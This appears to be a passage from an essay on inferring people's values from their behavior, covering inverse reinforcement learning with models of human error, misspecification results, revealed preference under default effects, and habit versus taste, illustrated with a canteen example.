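Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. The odds are heavily against that, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. An observer who could read her algorithm might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, provided that the part labeled as her estimate of winning really was one.

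Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, had already asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. These facts include Karl's physical history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. This is difficult because beliefs and desires explain behavior only in combination, as with the man and his can of anchovies, so the interpreter has to assign both at once.

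Donald Davidson's solution was a principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, which means reading people as consistent, and correspondence, which means reading them as mostly right about their surroundings. According to Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, anyone who successfully interprets a speaker by Davidson's method must conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his behavior and be ones we would have had in his place, but he did not require perfect rationality. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that for Lewis everyday psychology attributes only "a modicum of rationality" to people, and that it applies to whole systems of belief and desire rather than single desires.

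Charity rules out the absurd rows in the table. A woman who wants animals to suffer but acts against that goal at every meal lacks even a modicum of rationality, and few of us can imagine valuing nothing at all. But charity is an assumption the interpreter adds to the evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

The charitable interpretation also varies with the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would charitably interpret the same person in three different ways. In the canteen, a vegan colleague will find concern for animals the obvious explanation, while a colleague who has never thought about the welfare of chickens may assume the office worker is sensibly watching her cholesterol. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't think decision theory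 can settle such disputes. Its theorems derive beliefs and desires from consistent preferences, but they argue that these theorems either leave the interpretation open, don't apply to ordinary people, or require information that the interpreter can't get.

Lewis accepted that everyday psychology has no settled answer in some odd cases, but an assistant that has to order lunch by noon still has to choose an answer.

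### Assumptions that people share

People infer each other's values all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs with the same policy. No observation of behavior could confirm one, so he treats them as part of the definition of a person's reward. One that almost everyone shares is that the effect of social security numbers on prices is a bias rather than something people value.

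The post tries assuming that expressions of regret reveal what people want. Someone randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. Under this assumption, the learner can conclude that the person prefers the sword. But the person could still be perfectly irrational, since they might want the sword, try to lie about it, and fail. If they also consistently try to get the sword in further trials, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are rational and want it.

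The office worker in the canteen might be upset to learn that the lentils contained beef stock. Under the same assumption, that reaction would be evidence against both the indifferent explanation and the negated one. But people also express or hide regret for other reasons, as when they thank an elderly relative for an unwanted present. Armstrong concedes that a learner that needs a complicated description of when regret is sincere must again separate values from noise and bias.

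De Font-Reaulx relies on plausible connections between values, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms these connections are another normative assumption. The indifferent explanation predicts the same behavior without any structure of values behind it.

Predictive success can't replace such assumptions, because every row of the table predicts the office worker's lunches perfectly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as a rational agent when that helps predict its behavior. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another of Armstrong's posts, replies that finding out what people want is a different task from predicting what they will do.

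### Learning how someone plans

If a learner sometimes knows a person's goal, it can study the planner directly. A colleague who sees the office worker run for her train every evening can assume she wants to catch it. If she keeps missing it by two minutes, she is probably underestimating the walk. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a planner from tasks with known goals and then use it to infer unknown goals.

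The experiments used simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and every type also had a noisy version. One method learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. Another had no known rewards, so it started with a network trained to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. This starting point assumes that the agent is close to rational. The score for an inferred reward was the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a share of the maximum.

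Averaged over all agents, the method with known rewards scored about 90% and the method with the near-rational start scored about 86%. Networks that assumed a perfect planner scored 67%, and those that assumed a noisily rational one scored 80%. With neither the near-rational start nor known rewards, the score fell to about 3% in one version and below zero in another.

The version that scored 3% was also the best at predicting behavior. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the same method with the near-rational start. It predicted agents' actions better despite having learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Steinhardt had warned more generally, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2018), that calling a variable in a model "the utility function" doesn't make it one.

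When the agent was a perfect planner, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the planner. But their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact algorithm scored only 9% on noisily rational agents and 72% on average, well below both learning methods. Learning the planner recovered less of the reward when the agent was rational, but more when the kind of errors wasn't known in advance.

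The experiment involved no people and assumed that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. For example, a woman who misjudges the walk to the station may still choose her lunch well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adds that methods of this kind tie rationality to the scenario as a whole, so they can't separate biased responses to it from responses that avoid the bias. The colleague also needs to know that the office worker wants to catch her train, and that knowledge depends on a shared normative assumption.

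The theoretical paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer gains from particular assumptions about the planner when a person is still finding out what they like, such as a new employee trying the canteen's dishes. If the observer assumes only that the newcomer's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which dish is best for the newcomer but not how much better it is. A very crude rule achieves this by assigning all the reward to whatever the newcomer chose last. The result closely resembles the greedy explanation in the table. It is enough to pick a dish for the newcomer but doesn't explain the newcomer's choice. If the newcomer's choices instead settle into the softmax rule with a known noise level, their frequencies also reveal how far apart the dishes are in value.

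Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive how well their choices turn out. Suppose the lentils are good on 80% of days, but the office worker notices only three out of every four good days. She will choose exactly as an unbiased person would in a canteen where the lentils are good on 60% of days. They prove that observers who see only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two people they are watching, however long the record.

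Intervening can help with some biases. The cook could serve her spoiled lentils several days in a row and then let her choose again. An unbiased person would give up on them, but a person with a strong confirmation bias, already sure that the lentils are good, would explain away the bad meals and choose them again. Biechy and colleagues prove that with enough spoiled meals, the observer can tell these two people apart as reliably as he likes, if the person was confident enough at the start. The test doesn't detect someone who overlooks a quarter of the good days, because she recognizes a bad lunch as well as anyone. It also works only because the observer has already narrowed the possible planners to two.

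## Choosing what to assume about human error

A learner can infer a person's values from behavior only by assuming something about how that person errs, so the practical problem is which assumptions to make. Researchers have tried two strategies. One is to write a formula for the errors and use it to infer values from choices. The other is to leave the errors mostly unexplained and trust only the choices that a known source of error didn't change.

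### Three formulas for error

The softmax rule from the voucher example becomes a model of error if the colleague treats the office worker's daily shocks as mistakes and not as passing tastes. Computer scientists call this *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(α u(a))

Here u(a) is the value of act a, and α, the inverse of the noise scale, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows her mistakes disappear. On this model, the office worker prefers the vegetarian dish, and her one meat lunch was a slip. The slips have no pattern, except that those that lose more value are rarer.

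Many human errors do have a pattern. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes people who give in to whatever is close at hand. A reward U that arrives after a delay d is worth

U / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today. A month away the extra day hardly matters, and the later sum wins by $3.44 to $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

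Under this model, the office worker's nine vegetarian lunches could be lapses, and the one meat lunch could be what she had planned. In one such case, the lentils are ready at once and the meat takes five minutes in a queue. She values the lentils at 5 and the meat at 8, and her k is 1 per five minutes. At the counter the lentils are worth 5 to her and the meat only 4, so she takes the lentils. Five minutes earlier, at her desk, the lentils were worth 2.5 and the meat 2.67. She therefore sets out for the meat every day but comes back with lentils, except on the tenth day, when there happens to be no queue.

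*Rational inattention*, an idea the economist Christopher Sims developed around 2003, treats attention as something people spend. The diner could find out how good each dish is today, but looking takes effort, so she looks only as hard as it is worth. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that, with a standard measure of the cost of information, her choices follow

P(a|x) ∝ p(a) exp(u(a,x) / λ)

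where x is the true state of today's menu, λ is the price of attention, and p(a) is how often she takes dish a over all days. This is noisy rationality with an added pull toward whatever she usually takes. If the lentils are the better lunch on 70% of days and the meat on the other 30%, always by a margin of 1.1λ, the formula has her taking the lentils on 90% of days. That includes three quarters of the days on which she would have preferred the meat had she looked.

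All three formulas fit a diner who chooses lentils 90% of the time, so counting her lunches won't show which one describes her, but changing the canteen might. A hyperbolic discounter would switch to meat if she could order from her desk. An inattentive diner would choose lentils only 70% of the time if a large board described both dishes so clearly that reading it took no effort. Neither change should affect a noisily rational diner.

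### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that weights many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise level by how well each would explain an observed series of actions. The program also distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* one expects to stick to today's plan, while a *sophisticated* one knows she will be tempted and plans around it.

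Their examples are walks on a small grid of streets with places to eat. Alice takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. An identical donut shop stood nearer her starting point, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone there. The program infers that Alice either acts very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

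Beth reaches the same café by a longer route that avoids the second donut shop. She may be sophisticated, taking the detour as a form of self-control. But her route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If the program doesn't assume that Beth knew it was closed, it also considers the possibility that she wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge these cases. In one experiment, 120 people had seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. For Alice's route, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's, to explanations in which she avoided it. In another experiment, people without this background wrote their own explanations, and false beliefs and plain preferences came up more often than temptation. The program's three most likely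 explanations of each walk matched theirs, because temptation explains these walks only if the values of the café and the donut fall within a narrow range.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips by one walker. Two ended at the donut shop, and one took the long way round to the café. The program assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café, and 54% of the participants judged that she did. A program that didn't model temptation would have inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. However, the 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The result is decent evidence that people don't simply count visits, but weaker evidence that their judgments match the program's.

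Human agreement is also an odd test of accuracy, because Alice is a figure on a grid with no true preference to check the judges against. The experiments show instead that the program shares some of our everyday assumptions about temptation, and Evans and colleagues themselves want other standards for judging such programs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that this model and others like it assume the person's policy stays fixed, which excludes a newcomer still finding out what she likes.

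### What a wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how values lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Nobody has such an account, so every formula for human error is misspecified, meaning that it differs from the process that produced the data. The important question is whether a roughly correct model leads to roughly correct inferences about people's values.

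Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to score inferences about it. They gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Learners that assumed noisy rationality did badly, and some would have done better by ignoring the behavior and keeping their initial guess. For example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the distance she plans for. A learner that assumes she plans far ahead infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Watching her repeat the trip would only make the learner more confident in this mistake.

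A learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality. It could even use either of two formulas for short-sightedness in place of the other. For the canteen, this suggests that the colleague should first find out whether the office worker is impatient or inattentive, and worry less about the exact value of k or λ.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not she cared much about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same if she cared little, but swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the learner about half the information it needed to distinguish four possible rewards, while watching the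 far-sighted one gave it almost none. Similarly, a diner who sometimes gives in and eats the meat can reveal more about how much the lentils are worth to her than one who never wavers, but only if the learner knows that she is giving in.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for guarantees, but first showed that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead a learner to infer a very wrong reward. Their result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to push a lever. Given any model and any finite record of behavior, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction alters the person's behavior at exactly the actions that happen to be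 in the record. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, which seems right.

Their good news is an upper limit on the average error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̂ is the inferred one, and D measures how far the person's behavior diverges from the model in the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the reward moves away from the best one. Improving the model shrinks D and therefore the limit on the error. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone choose it over vanilla, raising it further must never send them back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also gave a simple navigation problem that violates it.

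The limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose an office worker cares only about the coffee and values tomorrow at 0.85 of today, but her colleague assumes 0.90. Hong and colleagues prove a separate limit on D for this kind of error, and with the canteen's numbers it is about 32. The actual divergence is less than 0.001, because the wrong discount factor changes the predicted share of vegetarian lunches by only about one percentage point.

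The researchers also collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from the flying. People misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misled a learner that assumed near-perfect play. As the researchers mixed more real human play into the learner's model of the players, the learner's error shrank, and they saw no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a large mistake. This is encouraging, though the learner had only one number to infer, and the players all had the same known goal.

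### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which wrong assumptions a learner can make about a person's behavior and still infer their rewards well enough. Noisy rationality was a fairly robust assumption. A learner that has the wrong noise level still ranks all policies in the right order. If it only needs to find the best policy, it can be wrong about much more, as long as the person sometimes takes every act and takes the best one most often. The assumption that people always choose the best act is not robust to any misspecification. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what acts lead to, if the learner must identify the best policy exactly. Skalse and Abate supposed that nearly correct parameters would give nearly correct rewards, but left the question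 open.

Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), showed that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are exactly reversed, and about 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards. A model is robust to a real person, up to an error ε, if every reward it could infer from that person's behavior lies within ε of the person's true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy-rationality model is robust in this sense exactly when the person acts as the model would under some reward within ε of the true one. Impatience and inattention therefore cause little error in the inferred reward when they affect behavior as a slight change in preferences would.

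They then prove that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about what you'd get by picking a reward at random. The same is true if the learner is even slightly wrong about the *dynamics*, the probabilities with which acts lead to their consequences.

The voucher scheme shows how this can happen. The office worker's discount factor is 0.85, she values the vegetarian dish at 2.20 more than the meat, and she has no interest in coffee. Her colleague assumes a factor of 0.90, so her lunches fit any value d for the dish (relative to the meat) and c for the coffee that satisfy d + 0.9c = 2.20. One solution is c = 100 and d = −87.8, which implies that she strongly dislikes the dish but eats it to get the coffee. If someone later corrects the factor to 0.85 but keeps this inferred reward, a vegetarian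 lunch is worth −87.8 + 85 = −2.8 compared with the meat. Maximizing the reward would then mean choosing meat every day, the opposite of what she wants.

Errors about dynamics work in much the same way. Say the colleague believes the lentils turn out well on half of all days. Valuing a good lunch at 2 and a bad one at 0 gives an average of 1, but so does valuing a good lunch at −98 and a bad one at 100. If the lentils really turn out well on 60% of days, the averages become 1.2 and −18.8.

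A woman who values coffee at 100 is implausible, and ruling out such extreme values nearly removes the problem. If a coffee is worth between 0 and 2.44 to her, correcting the discount factor changes the value of a vegetarian lunch by at most 0.12. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but add that this is not straightforward because the true reward must be among those that remain.

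Hong and colleagues call their message optimistic and expect better models to bring better rewards, while Skalse and Abate see a serious challenge to using IRL to learn what people want. Their theorems don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best and then put an upper limit on the average error. Skalse and Abate consider every reward that fits, and a model fails their test if even one of those rewards is bad.

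The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between two lists of numbers. Skalse and Abate object that by this measure a reward and its double can be far apart even though they imply the same behavior, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together. But their own measure can overstate small differences. It puts a diner who takes the vegetarian dish 50.1% of the time at the maximum distance of 1 from one who takes it 49.9% of the time, although an assistant that confused them would do neither much harm.

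For questions about motive, assuming a single best-fitting reward is more troubling. It takes for granted that the data can distinguish concern for animals from a taste for free coffee, and whether they can is often what the observer wants to know. The success in the landing pad case therefore doesn't carry over to the canteen case. The pessimistic theorems describe what a learner risks if it accepts any reward that fits, however strange. A colleague who identifies the right type of error and puts sensible limits on the possible values can do much better.

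### Good predictions from a wrong model

The grid experiments by Shah and colleagues showed that a learner can predict behavior well and still misread what the person wants. Evans and colleagues warn of the same mistake in the case of a smoker who wishes to quit, because a model in which he values smoking can predict his behavior very well.

Long-term plans make the problem worse. If the canteen offers a weekend in the mountains to anyone who eats a hundred vegetarian lunches in a row, the office worker, who dislikes lentils, might eat them for a hundred days and order a steak on day 101. A model in which she loves lentils predicts 100 of the 101 lunches correctly. A model that includes the prize but slightly underestimates her patience might predict that she gives up on day 98, which would make it wrong about days 98 to 100 and right about the steak. A learning system that picks the model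 with fewer errors will choose the one in which she loves lentils.

The lentil model fails when circumstances change, for instance if the canteen offers the same weekend for fifty lunches, because it gives her no reason to stop at fifty. A learner interested in her values should therefore give extra weight to the few days on which the two explanations disagree. That may not be enough for the smoker, because if he is in denial about the risks, he might keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, and the model that says he values smoking would predict this too.

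### Trusting only consistent choices

Economists who study defaults, the options that take effect when a person does nothing, know that people's choices shift for reasons unrelated to what they want, but they have several competing explanations of why. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, note that conclusions about people's welfare can depend on which explanation a researcher adopts, even when the data give little basis for choosing among them. A method that works under many of these explanations would be better.

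B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion for ranking a person's options in 2009. They distinguish the options from the *frame*, a feature of the situation that affects the choice but not what the options are worth to the person. By their criterion, option x is better than option y for someone who never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If the person chooses x in some frames and y in others, the criterion doesn't rank the two. A researcher may discard a choice before applying the criterion, but only with independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

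The criterion is cautious and supports few conclusions about the office worker. If both dishes were in stock every day, a single meat lunch is enough to leave them unranked. But if she took the meat only because someone had swapped the labels, the colleague could discard that lunch and conclude from the other nine that the vegetarian dish is better for her.

Goldin and Reck see two practical difficulties with this criterion. Researchers usually observe each person in only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices are consistent. They also can't use the criterion to learn about people whose choices change with the frame. Goldin and Reck instead use a method for drawing conclusions about groups.

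Suppose an employer offers a pension plan. When employees have to sign up (opt-in), 40% enroll. When the employer enrolls everyone who doesn't object (opt-out), 85% are in the plan. Taken at face value, the first figure says that most employees don't want the pension and the second says that most do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which option an employee prefers.
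- Which default an employee faces is unrelated to how that employee would choose under either one, as when the employer assigns defaults at random.
- Employees who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
- If the default moves anyone, it moves them toward the default option.

The 40% who sign up under opt-in have acted against the default. By the last assumption, they would also be in the plan under opt-out, so they are consistent and want to enroll. Likewise, the 15% who leave under opt-out would stay out under opt-in, so they are consistent and don't want the pension. Together, these groups make up 55% of employees, and 73% of them (40/55) want to enroll. The remaining 45% go along with whatever the default is. This calculation doesn't require any employee to face both defaults.

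What the other 45% want remains unknown. If none of them want the pension, 40% of all employees do, and if all of them want it, 85% do. Stronger or weaker assumptions change the range:

| What the researcher assumes | Consistent employees who want to enroll | All employees who want to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| The first three assumptions only | 73–100% | 25–100% |
| All four assumptions | 73% | 40–85% |
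| Also that those who follow the default want the pension at least as often as the rest | 73% | 73–85% |
| Also that they want it exactly as often | 73% | 73% |

The fourth assumption matters because some people might defy a default out of contrariness. Goldin and Reck show that without it, most people may prefer one option even though most choose the other under every default. Suppose 60% of employees enroll in a pension under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. As few as 30% might enroll under both defaults, while another 30% enroll only when they have to sign up and 40% only when they don't. If everyone in the last two groups would be better off without the pension, 70% of employees don't want it.

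A researcher can also try to learn what the people who follow the default want. One way is to compare them with consistent people of similar age, pay and so on, assuming that similar people want similar things. Another is to change how easily the default sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. For example, if the employer gives staff a paid hour to think it over, enrollment might rise from 40% to 55% under opt-in and fall from 85% to 80% under opt-out. The extra time would then have made another 20% of employees consistent, 15 points in favor and 5 against, so three quarters of this group want the pension. The range for the share of all employees who want it would shrink to 55–80%.

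They applied these methods to real records from a pension plan whose default varied. A sizable majority of the employees who chose consistently, whatever the default, preferred to enroll. Employees whose choices depended on the default were even more likely to want the pension, so looking only at consistent choosers would underestimate the share of the whole workforce that wanted it. Under plausible assumptions, most employees wanted to take part. Those likely to leave the firm within two years were an exception, and a disproportionate share of them preferred to stay out.

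The canteen could run the same test with an ordering app that preselects the meat for a random half of its customers and the lentils for the rest. If 40% order lentils when the meat is preselected and 85% order them when the lentils are preselected, fewer than half of those who accept preselected lentils (40 out of 85) would have ordered them if the meat had been preselected. The office worker's choice therefore tells the colleague little if she accepts preselected lentils. If she switches from preselected meat to lentils, the colleague can infer that she prefers the lentils without having to explain why other people stick with defaults.

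The test covers only errors that come from the default. If she orders the lentils under both settings because she doesn't know they contain beef stock, she makes the same mistake twice, and the assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences is false. The test also establishes what she prefers but not why.

The observer also has to decide what counts as a frame. In Goldin and Reck's example, a person picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season isn't a frame, because it changes which of the two the person prefers. An audience is harder to classify. Suppose the office worker orders lentils when colleagues can see her screen and meat when they can't. An observer who treats the audience as a frame will call her inconsistent and draw no conclusion about her preference, while one who thinks she values her colleagues' approval will conclude that she got what she wanted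 both times.

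## Separating values from habit

A worker who orders the lentils no matter which dish the app preselects may still be ordering them only because she had them yesterday. To find out, her colleague would have to know what she would choose today if she had eaten something else yesterday. Economists call the causal effect of a past choice on a present one *state dependence*.

Ordinary records of behavior often don't show whether someone acts from values or from habit. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) explains a similar problem with unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to become unemployed again. The experience may have changed their preferences, the prices they face or the options open to them, so that they now behave differently from an otherwise identical person who kept their job. Heckman calls this true state dependence. But people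 may also differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, and then a past spell of unemployment is only a sign of a difference that already existed. Heckman calls the resulting pattern *spurious* state dependence.

The two explanations lead to different policies. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that a short-term program against unemployment has lasting benefits because it prevents people from losing the work experience that makes them employable. Francis Cripps and Roger Tarling assumed in 1974 that people differ in how prone they are to unemployment, in which case the benefits end when the program ends.

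### Two offices

Suppose two offices each have a canteen. In the taste office, half the workers prefer vegetarian food and choose it with probability 0.947 every day, whatever they ate the day before. The other half prefer meat and choose the vegetarian dish with probability 0.053. In the habit office, nobody has a preference, and everyone repeats the previous day's choice with probability 0.9.

Two days of lunch records are not enough to distinguish the two offices. Half of all lunches are vegetarian in both. A worker in the taste office makes the same choice two days running with probability 0.947² + 0.053² = 0.90, the same rate as in the other office. On any two consecutive days in either office, 45% of workers take the vegetarian dish twice, 45% take the meat twice, and 5% switch in each direction.

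Now suppose the kitchen picks a worker who took the vegetarian dish yesterday and gives her meat today, without letting her choose. In the taste office, her preferences don't change, so the chance that she takes the vegetarian dish tomorrow is 0.9. (This is lower than the 0.947 for a worker who prefers the vegetarian dish, because she might prefer meat and have made a rare exception yesterday.) In the habit office, the chance is 0.1, because her most recent lunch was meat.

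After a meat-free Monday, 90% of workers in the habit office would choose the vegetarian dish on Tuesday and 82% on Wednesday, and the effect would fade over the following weeks. In the taste office, the share would be back at 50% on Tuesday.

### Longer records and passing moods

Records that cover a third day can distinguish the two offices without the kitchen forcing anyone's choice. Among workers who chose the vegetarian dish on Monday and meat on Tuesday, only 10% in the habit office return to the vegetarian dish on Wednesday. In the taste office, half do, because one lunch of each kind gives no evidence of which a person prefers. One-day departures from a routine are therefore five times as common where people have lasting tastes.

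Over a working year, each worker in the taste office eats vegetarian food on about 95% or about 5% of days, while nearly everyone in the habit office eats it on between 30% and 70% of days, in runs that last ten days on average.

The original office worker's record, nine vegetarian lunches and then one with meat, is too short to provide much evidence of which office she belongs in. It is about 1.3 times as likely in the habit office as in the taste office. Her eleventh lunch would be far more informative, because it has a 0.95 chance of being vegetarian if she belongs in the taste office and a 0.1 chance if she belongs in the habit office.

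Many studies pool everyone's records and measure how strongly the last choice predicts the next. In both offices, people who ate a vegetarian lunch yesterday are 80 percentage points more likely to eat one today, so pooling would wrongly suggest habit in the taste office. Heckman's remedy is to estimate a separate baseline for each person. With long enough records, the estimated effect of yesterday's lunch then drops to zero in the taste office and stays at 80 points in the habit office.

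This works only if people's tastes don't change. In a hypothetical third office, workers always take the vegetarian dish when they are in a vegetarian mood and the meat when they are in a meat mood. Each worker's mood has a 10% chance of flipping every night, and what they eat has no effect on it. This mood office produces exactly the same records as the habit office, however long the visitor watches, even though no one there acts from habit.

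| | Taste office | Habit office | Mood office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian share of all lunches | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choices that repeat the day before | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Return to vegetarian after *choosing* meat for a day | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Return to vegetarian after the kitchen *forces* meat for a day | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The forced lunch still works because it changes what the worker ate without changing her mood, but the kitchen must choose the day for reasons unrelated to mood. If it serves only meat whenever the vegetarian dish runs out, it does so on days when many people are in the mood for vegetarian food, which spoils the comparison again.

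In data on married women's employment, Heckman found that the unmeasured influences on whether a woman worked drifted over time, so they were less alike the further apart two decisions were. After he allowed for this, past work still strongly affected present work among women past their childbearing years, but only weakly among younger women. Cruder methods greatly exaggerated the effect of past work.

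Without some assumption about moods, a record of choices can never prove that habit exists. *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* (Kong, Dubé and Daljord, 2024) shows that the smallest share of choices that habit could explain is then always zero. This is because, in any record, each day's choice could be one the person would have made whatever they had chosen before.

### Loyal shoppers

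Supermarkets provide the best-studied natural version of the forced lunch. Shoppers tend to buy the same brand repeatedly, and *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand* (Keane, 2013) lists three possible sources of this pattern, which match the three offices: lasting tastes, shifting tastes that persist for a while, and a real effect of the last purchase. A temporary discount pushes some shoppers to a brand they would not otherwise have bought, and the question is whether they stay with it when the price goes back up.

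Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, studied purchases of refrigerated orange juice by 355 households and tub margarine by 429, recorded between 1993 and 1995. When a household bought Minute Maid juice on discount, it chose Minute Maid again the next time with probability 0.74, compared with 0.43 across all purchases. For Tropicana, the figures were 0.83 and 0.57. This suggests habit but doesn't rule out taste, since people who buy Minute Maid on discount probably like it more than the average shopper does.

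Dubé and colleagues' other tests are stronger. They shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. If the last purchase had only reflected lasting taste, it would have predicted the next one just as well after shuffling, but its predictive value disappeared. Shuffling can't rule out passing moods, because their effects also depend on the order of the trips. To address this, they used an idea from the econometrician Gary Chamberlain. A past discount can't change a shopper's passing moods, so it should affect today's choice only if it changed an earlier purchase that still matters. Adding the prices from each household's last purchase clearly improved the model's fit for both orange juice and margarine. Loyalty that began with a discount was also about as strong as other loyalty for orange juice, and only slightly weaker for margarine.

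Keane explains how the test with past prices can mislead. A worker who paid half price for the canteen's meat last week may now find the full price unfair. She may also be waiting for the next discount, or have taken the low price as a sign of bad meat. In each case, last week's price would affect her choice today even if she had formed no habit of eating meat. Dubé and colleagues concede part of this point and call the evidence from past prices suggestive.

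They also considered whether shoppers stick to a brand because they are still learning about it or don't want to search the shelves. Learning should slow as shoppers gain experience, but they saw little sign of that. They could not rule out reluctance to search, but it did not seem to explain the result. There is good evidence that past purchases have a real effect on later choices, but the size of that effect is much less certain. When Kong and colleagues added assumptions from economic theory to more recent shopping records, they found that loyalty accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the kinds of goods they studied.

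### Attachment that looks like inertia

People rarely change their health insurance, even when a cheaper plan becomes available. Economists have usually blamed obstacles to switching, such as paperwork, inattention and reluctance to change. In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this inertia would remain after allowing for each person's lasting preferences among plans. Someone may stay with an insurer, for example, because it covers their longtime doctor.

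One study used records from a subsidized insurance program for low-income adults in Massachusetts, where enrollees could change plans once a year. In 2012 the largest plan raised its average annual premium from $701 to $1,171, and about 17% of its continuing members left. In 2013 it cut the premium to $554, less than before the increase, but fewer than a third of those who had left came back. If only taste and price mattered, most of them should have returned. Their staying away suggests that people are reluctant to switch plans, though the number who moved when prices changed suggests that this reluctance is not very strong.

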